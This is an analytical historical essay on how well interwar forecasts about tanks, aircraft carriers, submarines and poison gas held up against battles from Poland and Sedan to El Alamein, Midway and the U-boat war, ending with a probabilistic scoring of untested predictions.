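The Treaty of Versailles banned German tanks, so Germany had fewer machines to test but also no large tank corps with interests to defend. Hans von Seeckt, who led the army after the war, had 57 committees study the war's lessons. Murray quotes their instructions, which were to examine how well prewar views had held up and which new problems remained unsolved. After a 1922 exercise with motor vehicles in the Harz mountains, Seeckt approved of the general idea but said that much about the vehicles' tactical use was still unclear. He sent the report to all staffs for study.

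From 1929 to 1933, the Germans secretly trained with the Red Army at a tank school near Kazan. A few dozen German officers learned to drive, shoot and command there, and engineers tested prototypes labeled "tractors." The prototypes were unreliable and the German army never put them into mass production, but the school gave Germany experienced instructors and showed how useful radios were. In Germany, units practiced with dummy tanks, which were cars covered in canvas or sheet metal. The dummies taught infantry and gunners to work alongside tanks, but could not show whether a real tank would break down or survive a hit.

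In August 1935 the army assembled an improvised panzer division at Munster for several weeks of exercises, mainly to see whether officers could move and command so many tanks together with their supporting troops. They could, and the army formed its first three panzer divisions that October. The exercises gave little evidence of how the division would do against a determined enemy.

The march into Austria in March 1938 tested the tanks' reliability more severely, although nobody resisted. Many tanks broke down on the road to Vienna, and the column ran short of fuel. Guderian, who led it, later put the breakdowns at no more than 30 percent, while his critics gave much higher figures. The Germans improved their fuel supply and repair services afterward.

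German exercises could also lead the army to reject an idea. In the 1920s some officers proposed using guerrillas to delay a French or Polish invasion. Kuo records that guerrilla warfare failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929, and the army never adopted the plan. The war revealed that the panzer divisions still had too many tanks for their infantry, but in training all arms had learned to cooperate, and tank crews had learned to withdraw and lure enemy tanks onto hidden antitank guns.

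### The Soviet maneuvers

The Red Army tested its ideas on a much larger scale. At maneuvers near Kiev in September 1935, it used more than 1,000 tanks. About 1,200 paratroopers dropped on an airfield, and transport planes then brought in more troops. The display convinced many of the foreign officers watching that the Soviet Union led the world in tanks and airborne forces. But because the army had rehearsed the maneuvers, they showed only that it had the equipment and could move it, not that its commanders could react to an enemy's unexpected moves.

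At the maneuvers in Belorussia a year later, Giffard Martel, a British tank officer, admired the fast Soviet tanks but thought their commanders handled them with little skill. His report helped persuade Britain to buy an American tank with the same type of suspension. Tukhachevsky's training department complained that a mechanized corps had attacked a defended line head-on without artillery support, which would have meant heavy losses in a real battle. It also complained of poor control. Few Soviet tanks had radios, so most crews had to follow their leader or watch for flags. The army couldn't yet coordinate the timing of its guns, aircraft, infantry and tanks as closely as the theory required.

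The Red Army soon became less likely to fix these problems. After having Tukhachevsky executed, Stalin had much of the officer corps killed or imprisoned, and defending the marshal's ideas became dangerous.

### French methodical battle

The French Army, by contrast, predicted that a well-organized defense would stop a breakthrough. In what it called methodical battle, senior commanders controlled the fight closely, and infantry advanced a few kilometers at a time behind heavy artillery fire, pausing after each advance while the guns moved up. Tanks mostly supported the infantry. In defense, massed artillery would break up a penetration while reserves arrived to seal it.

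The First World War supported this forecast well. Attackers had broken into defended fronts many times, but in the West the defenders had always formed a new line. French regulations in 1936 added that antitank guns could now stop tanks as machine guns had stopped infantry. This was plausible, because British tanks of the time couldn't survive a direct hit from even a small high-velocity gun.

Strategy and manpower favored the same approach. *We Can See Clearly Now* (Conetta, 2006) argues that France expected to fight first on friendly ground, close to its supplies, and needed time for allies to help. It relied on short-service conscripts and reservists, who could handle a tightly controlled battle more easily than an improvised one. France had also lost about 1.4 million men in the First World War, and few of its leaders wanted to repeat the offensives of 1914.

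France formed a light mechanized division in 1935, held armored trials in 1937 and 1938, and had more tanks than Germany would use against it. Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, proposed a professional armored force, but Conetta points out that each of his divisions would have had almost twice as many tanks as the German divisions of 1940 and might have been clumsy. French planners' mistake was to assume that an attacker would have to stop and wait for his guns and infantry, as in 1918, which would give the defender days to respond. Trucks, radios, and aircraft that could stand in for artillery made that assumption less safe, and the planners could have tested it by letting the attacking side in an exercise keep going.

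### Tanks in Spain

The Spanish Civil War of 1936–39 seemed to support the French. On October 29, 1936, fifteen Soviet tanks broke through Nationalist positions at Seseña, south of Madrid, and did considerable damage in the rear, but the Republican infantry failed to follow and the tanks had to withdraw. At Guadalajara in March 1937, an Italian motorized force with tiny tanks got stuck on muddy roads in bad weather, and Republican aircraft attacked it there. That October, about 50 faster Soviet tanks attacked at Fuentes de Ebro with infantry riding on top, and well over a third of the tanks were lost.

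None of these battles met the conditions of the breakthrough forecast. The Soviet Union sent fewer than 400 tanks to Spain over the whole war, fewer than the British had used at Cambrai in one morning. Commanders used them in small groups, crews had trouble talking to the Spanish infantry, and nobody had a motorized force of all arms ready to drive through a gap. Under the rule for conditional forecasts, the war left the claim about armored breakthrough largely untested. It was a much better test of the claim that tanks could fight without other arms, and the results counted heavily against that claim.

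Observers mostly drew the broader lesson from Spain that suited them. Conetta reports that French officers saw the war as confirming what they already believed. Guderian argued in 1937 that the war was too small a test of tanks to settle anything. He was correct, but the argument also suited him because he was building panzer divisions. In the Soviet Union, Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded tanks in Spain, argued that large tank formations were unwieldy and that tanks should support infantry. The Red Army broke up its tank corps in November 1939, two months after German panzer divisions overran Poland.

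## What tanks did in battle, 1939 to 1942

German panzer divisions crossed the Meuse River at Sedan in May 1940 and reached the English Channel a week later. No other event did as much for the reputation of the armored theorists. They had correctly forecast a breakthrough, but infantry and engineers made the breach at Sedan before any tank crossed the river, and French mistakes helped them. In the North African desert, British tanks that fought largely alone were repeatedly defeated. In the Soviet Union, German tanks broke through repeatedly in 1941 but did not win the war.

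### Poland

Germany invaded Poland on September 1, 1939, and its tanks and motorized troops broke through within days. The campaign was an easy test because the Germans attacked from several sides and the Soviet Union joined in on September 17. Quarterly Review lists several German generals who thought the campaign was no guide to a war against France, among them Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff.

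The army was also critical of its performance. *The Cut of the Scythe* (Rothbrust, 1988) reports that the army was satisfied with its doctrine of mobile warfare but considered its two lightest tank models obsolete and had too few of the newer ones. It judged its infantry far below the standard of 1914 and found that panzer and infantry formations coordinated poorly. On September 9 a panzer division drove into the outskirts of Warsaw and lost dozens of tanks in the streets, much as the British had lost tanks in a French village in 1917.

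### From the Ardennes to the Channel

The German plan for the west, which owed much to General Erich von Manstein, relied on a decoy. Army Group B attacked the Netherlands and northern Belgium and drew the best French and British forces north. Army Group A was to pass through the hilly, wooded Ardennes, cross the Meuse and drive to the coast behind them. It had about 1,750 of some 2,560 German tanks. According to Weapons and Warfare, it had seven of the ten panzer divisions, but also 35 ordinary infantry divisions that moved at walking pace.

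French planners thought the Germans would need five to nine days to get through the Ardennes and two weeks to reach the Meuse. Their own maneuvers had already contradicted this in 1938, when General André-Gaston Prételat simulated an attack there by seven divisions. The defense collapsed so completely that some officers doubted whether to publish the result. Prételat estimated that the Germans would need 60 hours to reach the river and a day to cross it. In 1940 they reached it in 57 hours and crossed the next day. His forecast was far more precise than anything the famous theorists wrote, and he based it on a study of one route rather than on a general theory of war.

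General Ewald von Kleist's panzer group led the advance from May 10, moving about 41,000 vehicles, including about 1,200 tanks, along a few narrow roads. Traffic backed up for about 160 miles. MilPub (2010) suggests that bombing could have stopped the advance there, but the Allies missed the chance. Guderian's corps, part of Kleist's group, entered Sedan on the evening of May 12.

Guderian had three panzer divisions with just under 800 tanks. He had fewer guns than the defenders, 141 to 174, and some of his batteries were still stuck in traffic. But the French 55th Division, which held the sector, consisted mainly of reservists over 30 who had spent their time on construction instead of training. The army had put one officer under arrest for 15 days for holding antitank practice in a quarry. Despite the construction work, most of the bunkers were unfinished.

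On May 13 German aircraft attacked the French positions for eight hours in place of the missing artillery. They caused only 56 casualties and destroyed no bunkers with direct hits. But they cut the telephone cables, most of which the French had laid in the open, and many gunners abandoned their guns. Infantry and engineers then tried to cross in rubber boats. North of the town they failed until an 88-millimeter antiaircraft gun silenced a bunker that covered the crossing. To the south, French shells destroyed 81 of the 10th Panzer Division's 96 boats, but the division got across because eleven men under Sergeant Walter Rubarth captured seven bunkers on their own initiative.

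That evening a garbled report started a rumor that German tanks were approaching the village of Bulson, several miles behind the river. Most of the 55th Division fled. The first German tank crossed the Meuse about twelve hours later, at 7:20 a.m. on May 14. Fuller had predicted that tanks in the rear would cause panic, and here a false report of them did. The men had also just been through eight hours of bombing, so fear of tanks was not the only cause.

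The French had a chance to push the Germans back. General Lafontaine, who commanded the 55th Division, was to counterattack with two infantry regiments and two tank battalions, but he spent the night waiting for an order and looking for his superior. His leading tanks reached the ridge at Bulson 17 hours after the original order to advance and a few minutes after the Germans. The fight was still close. French guns reduced one German tank company to a single working tank, which its crew drove back and forth to make it look like many. By late morning the French had lost 30 of 40 tanks. Allied bombers attacked the bridges the same day, and the Germans shot down 47 of the 109 British bombers.

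Guderian then turned west with two divisions and left the third, with an infantry regiment, to guard the bridgehead. The force left behind fought for the village of Stonne, which changed hands 17 times in three days. One heavy French tank there survived 140 hits. The two divisions heading west met far less resistance. *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* (Jennings, 2024) credits three extra truck detachments, carrying 4,800 tons of supplies, with keeping Kleist's group moving. When his superiors ordered a halt, Guderian described his advance as a "reconnaissance in force" and kept going. The Germans reached the coast on May 20, about 150 miles from Sedan.

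A day later, 88 British tanks struck the flank of Erwin Rommel's panzer division near Arras. They did real damage before German guns stopped them, and the British lost 60 tanks. Hundreds of thousands of Allied troops escaped by sea from Dunkirk. France signed an armistice on June 22.

All five steps of the breakthrough argument held in some form. The second step held least well, because at Sedan other arms broke through the defended zone for the tanks.

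### How much was luck

The speed of the victory led people to believe that Germany had secretly developed a new method called blitzkrieg, or lightning war. Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian, argued against this in his 1995 official German history of the campaign. According to HistoryNet's review of the book, *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, he argues that Germans hardly ever used the word, and never as the name of a doctrine. He also argues that most staff officers expected another war of attrition, and that the thrust through the Ardennes was a gamble that a decent Allied performance should have stopped.

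Frieser attributed the German victory to command rather than equipment. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days. The Germans also had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators. *Blitzkrieg*, a New York Journal of Books review of a later history, reports that French tanks were superior and could have seriously disrupted the advance on several occasions if the army had concentrated them in combined-arms divisions.

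Quarterly Review objects that Frieser attributes too much to chance. German officers learned in training to seize opportunities without waiting for orders, so Guderian's disobedience was a product of the system. His tanks had radios by design. Guderian had also set out much of the method in a 1937 book, *Achtung – Panzer!*, which recommended concentration, surprise, speed and a disregard for exposed flanks. The essay also readily credits Hitler, which is a reason for caution, but these points don't depend on his role. But Gross, in *Development of Operational Thinking in the German Army in the World War*, warns that the German system of delegating decisions did not work quite as its admirers imagine. In 1940 Guderian's superiors repeatedly tried to stop him.

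Frieser's argument is about what the high command planned, so it does not show that nobody forecast the result. Guderian had published a forecast close to it three years earlier.

Such a lucky victory is enough to confirm a forecast that massed tanks with supporting arms could break through a modern front. It is only weak evidence that they usually would, especially since the campaign might have gone differently had Lafontaine attacked the evening before. Because luck mattered, someone who in April 1940 gave France a one-in-three chance of collapse may have judged the odds better than someone who was certain France would collapse.

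French mistakes cannot explain the armored breakthroughs of 1941 and 1942. German tanks broke through in Yugoslavia and Greece in April 1941 and across the western Soviet Union that summer. In November 1942 the Red Army, with different generals and its own doctrine, broke through on both sides of Stalingrad and surrounded the German Sixth Army in about four days. But attackers usually struck weak sectors, such as those held by reservists at Sedan and poorly equipped Romanian troops near Stalingrad. The evidence supports a narrower forecast, that armor could break through where the attacker found a weak point and the defender reacted slowly. That forecast still counts as a hit, because looking for weak points was part of the theory.

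### British tanks in the desert

The desert war of 1941–42 was an unusually favorable test of the claim that tanks could fight with little help from other arms, because the terrain was open and Hobart had trained the British armored force in Egypt. Kuo finds that the British began almost every battle with more tanks, infantry and artillery than the enemy. Yet they failed twice, in May and June 1941, to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk, and they lost a great many tanks when they succeeded at the end of the year. In June 1942 Rommel, who commanded the German force in Africa, captured the port and drove them back into Egypt.

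In the desert, British commanders wanted a decisive battle of tank against tank. Rommel pushed his antitank guns forward, lured British tanks onto them and saved his own tanks for attacking supply columns, infantry and headquarters. Field artillery could have suppressed the antitank guns, but British armored divisions had left much of their artillery and infantry in the rear. In a 1932 article Liddell Hart had written that a tank force could easily overrun a "few scattered guns." British tanks had plenty of room to go around the German guns, but the Germans had more guns on the flank.

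Relying on tanks weakened the infantry too. Because the army treated the tank as its main antitank weapon, infantry commanders insisted on having tanks close by, so the army spread its tanks out in the operation that relieved Tobruk. At the First Battle of El Alamein in July 1942, British infantry captured positions at night, but their supporting guns and tanks got lost or never set out, and German tanks destroyed entire brigades at dawn.

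The British recovered by returning to the methods of 1918. At Alam Halfa, at the end of August, British crews hid their tanks and antitank guns in the folds of a ridge and held their fire until the Germans were within 300 yards. More than 100 field guns supported them. The army then retrained for almost two months. At the Second Battle of El Alamein, which began on October 23, the opening bombardment destroyed up to half the enemy's antitank guns, and infantry advanced behind moving curtains of shellfire. Bernard Montgomery, the British commander, had predicted 10 to 12 days of fighting and 13,000 casualties, and the battle lasted 12 days with 13,110 casualties.

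Kuo concludes that the British army had overspecialized because it neglected proven skills for a new one that could not do the job alone. In 1942 the British also received better American tanks and better antitank guns, their advantage in numbers grew, and Rommel was at the end of a very long supply line. These factors also help explain why the British won so clearly in the autumn, but they explain the earlier defeats less well, because the British had often been stronger then too. At the time, commanders on both sides also blamed the lack of cooperation. General Henry Wilson, who had led the British desert force, called the belief that tanks could win alone a "pernicious doctrine."

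Kuo leaves out the British victory over the Italians in the winter of 1940–41, partly because Italian morale was low and Italian tanks were poor. That victory included British armor's best success, when a small force crossed the desert and cut off the retreating Italian army at Beda Fomm. But infantry, guns and armored cars blocked the road there while tanks attacked from the side, so the battle is weak evidence that tanks could fight alone.

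### Where the advance stalled

Defenders learned to separate tanks from the troops behind them. South of the Somme in June 1940, the French fortified villages and woods for all-round defense and held up some German armored attacks for several days, but they had too few reserves left to exploit the delay. At Tobruk in April 1941, Australian infantry stayed in their trenches while German tanks drove past. The Australians stopped the German infantry that followed and left the tanks to the guns farther back.

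The largest test of how far an armored advance could go began on June 22, 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union with about 3,500 tanks and more than 600,000 horses. The Red Army had over 20,000 tanks and lost most of them by the end of the year. Having more tanks evidently helped little without the organization to use them. Few Soviet tanks had radios, many broke down or ran out of fuel, and commanders often sent them in without artillery or infantry.

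German panzer groups surrounded whole Soviet armies near Minsk, Smolensk, Kiev and Vyazma and took hundreds of thousands of prisoners. But HistoryNet notes that the Germans rarely sealed these encirclements completely. They relied mostly on infantry to close them, and the infantry came up on foot, so the tanks either waited for them or left gaps.

Moscow was more than 600 miles from the border, about four times the distance from Sedan to the sea. Trucks wore out on bad roads, and the Germans had to convert Soviet railways to their own gauge. By early September, weeks before the autumn mud and winter cold set in, only about half their tanks were fit for action. Halder noted in his diary in August that the army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. On December 5 the Red Army counterattacked outside Moscow and pushed the Germans back.

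In 1941 the Germans outran the Soviet reserves in one battle after another, but the Soviet Union kept raising new armies to replace those it lost. Triandafillov's case for a series of linked offensives fits that year better than Fuller's idea of paralyzing an army through its headquarters. Surrounded Soviet units often fought on for weeks without contact with higher command.

### The dispute over Liddell Hart

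After the war Liddell Hart argued that conservative British generals had ignored their own tank theorists while the Germans had learned from them. Kuo says this account prevailed until the 1980s, when historians noticed that the interwar British army had favored mechanization. The political scientist John Mearsheimer made the sharpest attack in *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988), arguing that Liddell Hart had lost faith in armored offensives during the 1930s and was telling readers by 1939 that the defense had the advantage. The fall of France ruined his reputation. In Mearsheimer's account, he then rebuilt it with the help of defeated German generals, who had reasons to please an influential and sympathetic Englishman.

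The best-known example is Guderian's memoirs. The 1952 English edition has a paragraph, missing from the German original, that credits Liddell Hart with the idea of long-range armored strikes and with proposing a division of tanks and armored infantry. Liddell Hart had written to Guderian to suggest the addition, in very similar words. The claim that Liddell Hart proposed such a division is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1928, when, according to Kuo, he would consider adding only a company of "land-marines" to an armored force.

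The historian Azar Gat defended Liddell Hart in the 1990s. Using German military journals and documents from between the wars, he argued that German officers had closely followed British writing on tanks, including Liddell Hart's. If so, the added paragraph exaggerated a real influence rather than inventing one.

Liddell Hart's accuracy is a separate question from his influence, and only what he published before May 1940 can count toward it. In the 1920s he forecast that deep armored thrusts would defeat armies, and in the late 1930s that a modern defense would usually hold. The first forecast was right about 1940, while the second was closer to the truth by the summer of 1942. His defenders can also say that he had wanted mobile reserves of the kind that failed to arrive in time at Sedan. But anyone who relied on his latest advice in 1939 would have been badly unprepared for the German offensive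 of May 1940.

### How the armored forecasts scored

| Claim | Main evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks working with other arms can break through a defended front and outrun the reserves | Poland, France, the Soviet Union, Stalingrad | Held, usually against weak sectors |
| Tanks will make the first breach themselves | At Sedan, infantry and engineers made it | Failed at Sedan, though tanks did it elsewhere |
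| Disrupting headquarters will paralyze an army | French command broke down, but surrounded Soviet units fought on | Partly held |
| Tanks need little help from infantry and artillery | British defeats in the desert | Failed |
| Speed will protect tanks from antitank guns | German gun screens in the desert | Failed |
| One deep breakthrough can decide a war | France surrendered, the Soviet Union did not | Held against France only |
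| Beating a large industrial state will take a series of offensives | The Soviet Union replaced its lost armies in 1941 | Held |

The claim about paralysis is the hardest to judge. The French command was slow before any German tank came near it, so its breakdown is only partly evidence for Fuller. The Germans captured General Giraud days after he took command of the French Ninth Army, which Fuller could cite as support, but by then that army was already collapsing.

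## Aircraft carriers, submarines and poison gas

A pattern found by comparing bombing with armor may be true only of those two weapons. Aircraft carriers, submarines and poison gas can serve as held-out cases, which are set aside while the pattern is being found and then used to test it. The test isn't blind, because anyone who runs it knows how the Second World War went, but the forecasts about these weapons came largely from different experts and were tested in different trials than the forecasts about bombing and armor.

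Aircraft did sink battleships, though rarely by the method Mitchell had promoted. The British expected sonar to defeat submarines, but German crews got around it by attacking on the surface at night. Gas never fell on British cities, so nobody found out what it would have done there.

### Mitchell's bombing tests

In early 1921 Mitchell pressed the US Navy into letting his airmen bomb captured German warships. That July they sank the battleship *Ostfriesland* off Virginia. *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), written by the commander of the navy's aircraft at the tests, reports that the ship lay at anchor with no crew to repair damage or fire back, and that a line of destroyers guided the bombers to her. Sixteen bombs hit her but did little vital damage. The last seven bombs dropped, of 2,000 pounds each, all missed, but some exploded in the water beside her and broke the hull.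 She sank within 22 minutes.

In a more realistic test, aircraft dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet on the old American battleship *Iowa* as it zigzagged, and two hit. Johnson objected that 15 would have hit a ship the size of *Ostfriesland*, and that near misses could sink ships too. Both points are fair, but *Iowa* was also an easier target than a battleship in combat, because it moved slowly and did not shoot back.

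*IJN Aerial Attack Tactics* (The Tides of History, 2020) explains that bombers in level flight rarely hit moving ships because a ship moves while the bomb falls. A bomb takes about 16 seconds to fall 4,000 feet and at least 35 seconds to fall 20,000. In 35 seconds a ship making 30 knots travels nearly 1,800 feet, about twice the length of a large carrier, and its captain can turn after seeing the bombs drop. The record from 1921 to 1942 fits this explanation.

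| Target | Height of attack | Bombs | Direct hits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ostfriesland*, anchored, 1921 | About 2,000 feet | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| *Iowa*, moving slowly, 1921 | 4,000 feet | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Japanese ships at Midway, 1942 | 3,600 to 25,000 feet | 314 | Probably 1 | 0.3% |

People drew opposite conclusions from the sinking. General John Pershing hoped that nobody would treat tests on obsolete ships as conclusive. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2021), Mitchell replied that the rules had restricted his airmen more than the navy, and that a battleship loaded with ammunition would have suffered further explosions. A navy board argued that bombers would seldom hit from heights safe from antiaircraft fire, and that bombs dropped from lower down could not pierce modern deck armor, according to a summary of its report in Time's *Direct Hits*. The board was right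 about high-level bombing, but its conclusion that aircraft were no serious menace to battleships did not follow, because aircraft had other ways to attack.

### War games and exercises at sea

Admiral William Sims, president of the Naval War College, had described one of those other ways to Congress in February 1921. According to *'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021), he said that a carrier might become a more powerful ship than a battleship. Torpedo planes could attack a fleet from several sides at once, and he saw no way to stop them. He also said that torpedoes still tended to break when aircraft dropped them. Asked whether other officers agreed, Sims said that the college would play the question out on its game board once it had settled the rules.

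The rules mattered because players cannot learn from a game how often bombs hit. Someone has to supply that number, and the players can then see what follows from it. Murray describes a game in late 1923 in which one side launched 200 aircraft and damaged the other's carriers and one of its battleships. The players concluded that enemy carriers should be the first target, and learned that a carrier's strength lay in how many aircraft it could launch at once. Joseph Reeves, who had supervised games at the college, took command of the small carrier *Langley* in 1925 and within a year raised the number of aircraft it could operate from 14 to 48.

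The games also produced doubtful advice. After bombs put both large American carriers out of action in a 1925 game, the staff recommended building several small ones instead. In the war, the navy relied mainly on large carriers for its big strikes.

The annual exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, tested things that a game board could not. In January 1929 the carrier *Saratoga* launched 70 aircraft at the Panama Canal from 140 miles away. The attack was a complete surprise, and the umpires ruled two sets of locks destroyed. Then enemy battleships found *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" her, and a submarine "sank" her again. The other carrier, *Lexington*, had already blundered to within 15 miles of battleships hidden by a squall. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the umpires should have ruled her sunk too but wanted to keep her in the exercise. The exercise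 supported both Admiral William Pratt, who commanded the attacking side and thought the canal was worth the loss of a carrier, and the fleet's commander, who worried about how exposed the carriers had been.

In 1932 *Lexington*'s aircraft carried out a mock raid on Pearl Harbor. Marcus Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, reports that official evaluations treated such successes cautiously, and that in 1939 Admiral Ernest King was still warning against using carriers for sustained strikes. Some of this caution was reasonable, since British carrier aircraft around 1930 could not easily fly at night or in bad weather. The Naval Historical Society of Australia dates really effective carrier aircraft from about 1937.

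### Taranto, Pearl Harbor and Midway

On the night of November 11, 1940, 21 British biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in harbor at Taranto. Their torpedoes put three battleships out of action, and the British lost two aircraft. At Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers sank four American battleships and damaged four more. *Arizona*, one of the four that sank, blew up after a bomber in level flight hit the ship from about 10,000 feet. High-level bombing could therefore sink a battleship that was not moving, as it had in 1921.

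Those ships were all in harbor. Three days after Pearl Harbor, land-based Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* at sea, mostly with torpedoes, while they were maneuvering and firing back. That settled the general claim that aircraft could sink battleships.

Carriers were both sides' main weapons at Midway in June 1942. American dive bombers fatally damaged four Japanese carriers in one day. They dived steeply and released their bombs low, which left a ship little time to turn. The American carriers lost most of their torpedo planes, which scored no hits, so Sims had been wrong to think such attacks unstoppable.

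The battle also tested the army's B-17s against ships at sea. Their commanders claimed 22 direct hits. Craven and Cate (1948), in *Plans and Early Operations, January 1939 to August 1942*, compared the claims with Japanese testimony and concluded that the B-17s had probably scored one hit, on a transport. *Epic Story of American Bombing*, a newspaper account from that June, had presented the battle as evidence for high-altitude bombing. General Delos Emmons, who commanded the army in Hawaii, still called the method effective if enough airplanes took part.

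Craven and Cate partly excuse the crews, who were exhausted from long searches, had trained little, and attacked in groups far smaller than their doctrine required. Even so, one hit in 314 bombs is a very poor result. At that rate, a 50% chance of at least one hit would take about 218 bombs, or 38 B-17s carrying the average load dropped at Midway. Craven and Cate, who were writing the air force's own history, concluded from the later Pacific war that bombers had little success against ships at sea until they attacked from very low altitude.

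Forecasters were therefore right that aircraft could sink battleships, but wrong that high-level bombers could sink moving ones. Mitchell's tests on *Ostfriesland* and *Iowa* had already pointed to both results.

The games' contribution to the American victory is harder to judge. Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2018) calls it enormous and perhaps decisive. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said in 1960 that the games had left nothing to surprise him except Japan's suicide attacks. He was praising his old college, and the navy's humiliating night defeat at Savo Island in August 1942 suggests that he exaggerated. Jones emphasizes what the navy had to learn in combat, and says it did not have a mature system for fighting with several carriers together until 1943–44. By then, commanders were sending a continuous flow of aircraft over the target instead of the single massed strikes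 favored in the games. The games and exercises had shown what carriers might do and how easily they could be lost, but not how to operate a fleet of them.

### Sonar and the U-boats

In 1917 German submarines, or U-boats, sank ships so fast that Britain feared running out of food. Twenty years later the British Naval Staff assured a government committee on shipping that submarines should never again present that problem. Its confidence rested on convoys and on ASDIC, the British name for sonar. A transmitter under the ship's hull sent out pulses of sound, and the echoes showed a submerged submarine's distance and direction, according to Eden Camp, a museum in Yorkshire.

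ASDIC worked, but mostly in favorable conditions. Crews practiced largely by day against submerged submarines. British submariners considered a submerged daylight attack by far the most effective, according to the Friends of the Royal Navy Submarine Museum's *British and Allied Submarine*. Their submarines in the Mediterranean had tried attacking in packs, but combined fleet maneuvers did not include night exercises without lights until 1939. Exercises built around a navy's own preferred tactics provide little evidence of how an enemy with different preferences will fight.

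German commanders preferred to attack on the surface at night. ASDIC could not reliably detect a surfaced submarine, and lookouts had trouble seeing its low hull in the dark. On the surface a U-boat could also make about 17 knots, faster than any convoy and many escorts. German crews had already used this tactic in the First World War, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, described it in a book published in 1939.

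In October 1940 U-boats sank 20 of the 35 ships in convoy SC 7 within a few nights. In 1942 they sank about 6.3 million tons of shipping, roughly as much as in 1917. The Naval Staff had some reason for calm in the short run, because Germany started the war with only 57 submarines, 39 of them ready for action. But its forecast of "never again" covered the long run too.

Historians disagree about who was overconfident. The U.S. Naval Institute blames the British for basing their doctrine on a single device, ASDIC (sonar), that they had never tested in combat. Franklin (2001), in *British anti submarine tactics 1926-1940*, found that the navy's specialists had understood its limits. They thought that a ship within about ten miles of an accurately reported submarine had a fair chance of hunting it down, but that ASDIC could not clear even a small area of submarines. They also knew that submarines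 could attack on the surface, and had no way to counter this before radar. Planners higher up believed that ASDIC could search wide areas of ocean, so they sent ships on patrols that found little instead of using them to escort convoys.

Franklin's account is more convincing, because in the first nine months of the war a U-boat that revealed itself near ships with ASDIC had a good chance of being damaged or destroyed. The specialists' forecast, which applied only to such U-boats, was therefore right. The planners received it without that condition, which made it wrong, much as the bombing casualty estimates had lost their caveats by the time they reached the Ministry of Health.

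The Allies eventually overcame the U-boats with short-wave radar, long-range aircraft, codebreaking and many more escorts. In May 1943 Germany lost about 41 submarines and withdrew most of the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. ASDIC remained useful throughout, especially against U-boats that radar had forced to dive.

### The expected gas attack

Gas had caused nearly 200,000 casualties in the British Army alone during the First World War, and many people expected bombers to drop it on cities in the next war. Lord Halsbury said that a single gas bomb in Piccadilly Circus would kill everyone between the Thames and Regent's Park. Haldane, who had helped design some of the first gas masks, worked through the arithmetic and called such talk fantastic nonsense.

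A one-ton bomb might hold three-quarters of a ton of phosgene, a lung poison that would fill 6,000 cubic feet as a gas. One part phosgene in 20,000 parts air can kill within five minutes, so the bomb could poison 120 million cubic feet of air. In a layer 12 feet deep, that would cover more than a third of a square mile. But this assumes that the gas spreads evenly and that everyone stays outdoors.

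Haldane checked the theory against an accident. In May 1928 a tank in the Hamburg docks burst and released 11 tons of phosgene, enough by the same arithmetic to poison over five square miles. People had no warning, and many were outdoors. The gas put 300 people in the hospital and killed ten. Haldane estimated that the same weight of explosive bombs would be perhaps fifty times as deadly.

He assumed about 100 casualties per ton of explosive, which proved far too high. Over the whole war, German air attacks killed slightly less than one civilian in Britain per ton. At that rate, 15 tons would have killed about 13 people, hardly more than the accident did. At the higher rate for night raids on large cities, they would have killed about 70. On these figures, explosives were still deadlier than the gas, but by far less than fifty times. The comparison also rests on one accident, in which the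 wind carried the gas mainly over open ground.

The British government prepared for gas more thoroughly than for other bombs. By the end of 1937 it had made 19.5 million mask containers, and during the Munich crisis of September 1938 it issued about 38 million masks. Officials planning civil defense that year assumed that a quarter of the bomb load would be gas. *The Expected Attack* suggests that this emphasis had causes besides the likelihood of a gas attack. Government chemists had studied gas for years, while the government had refused to pay for research on explosive and incendiary bombs. People could also do something to protect themselves from gas.

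### Why nobody dropped it

Germany and Britain both held large stocks of gas throughout the war, and neither used it on the other's cities. The most common explanation is deterrence, with each government holding back because it expected retaliation. In May 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Italy had sprayed mustard gas in Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in the 1930s, and Japan used gas in China, both against victims who could not reply in kind. But those victims also had few masks, so the same cases also fit the view that gas was not worth using on people who had protection.

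Haldane's comparison supports that second view, since a bomber could carry explosives or incendiaries instead. But the comparison may not apply to nerve agents. German chemists had discovered the first, tabun, in 1936, and the British did not know of it. A mask alone would not have fully protected people against tabun, because it also enters through the skin. German leaders seem to have feared, mistakenly, that the Allies had similar weapons, which would again make deterrence the explanation.

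Law and moral revulsion probably mattered less. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but in 1940 Britain planned to use gas against German troops if they landed. Some writers think being gassed as a soldier made Hitler reluctant to use gas, yet his government murdered people with it in extermination camps.

The best evidence about British motives comes from July 1944, when Churchill asked his military advisers to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against them, partly because they doubted that gas would be decisive and partly because Germany could retaliate. Nobody can say whether deterrence or doubts about the weapon would have been enough alone.

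### Scoring a threat that nobody carried out

The forecast that gas would be dropped on British cities was wrong, which left the forecast of its effects there untested.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that someone in 1939 saw a 50 percent chance that gas, if used, would devastate London. If gas was that destructive, both sides had good reason to hold back, so the chance of a war without gas attacks might have been 80 percent. If it wasn't, few commanders would have bothered to use it, and the chance might have been 90 percent. After a war without gas attacks, that person should lower the estimate only from 50 percent to 47 percent.

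Suppose the same person gave even odds to the claim that a few raids would make Londoners stop working. The chance that Londoners would work through months of raids might be 5 percent if the claim were true and 90 percent if it were false. Because they did keep working through the Blitz, the person's estimate that the claim is true should fall from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

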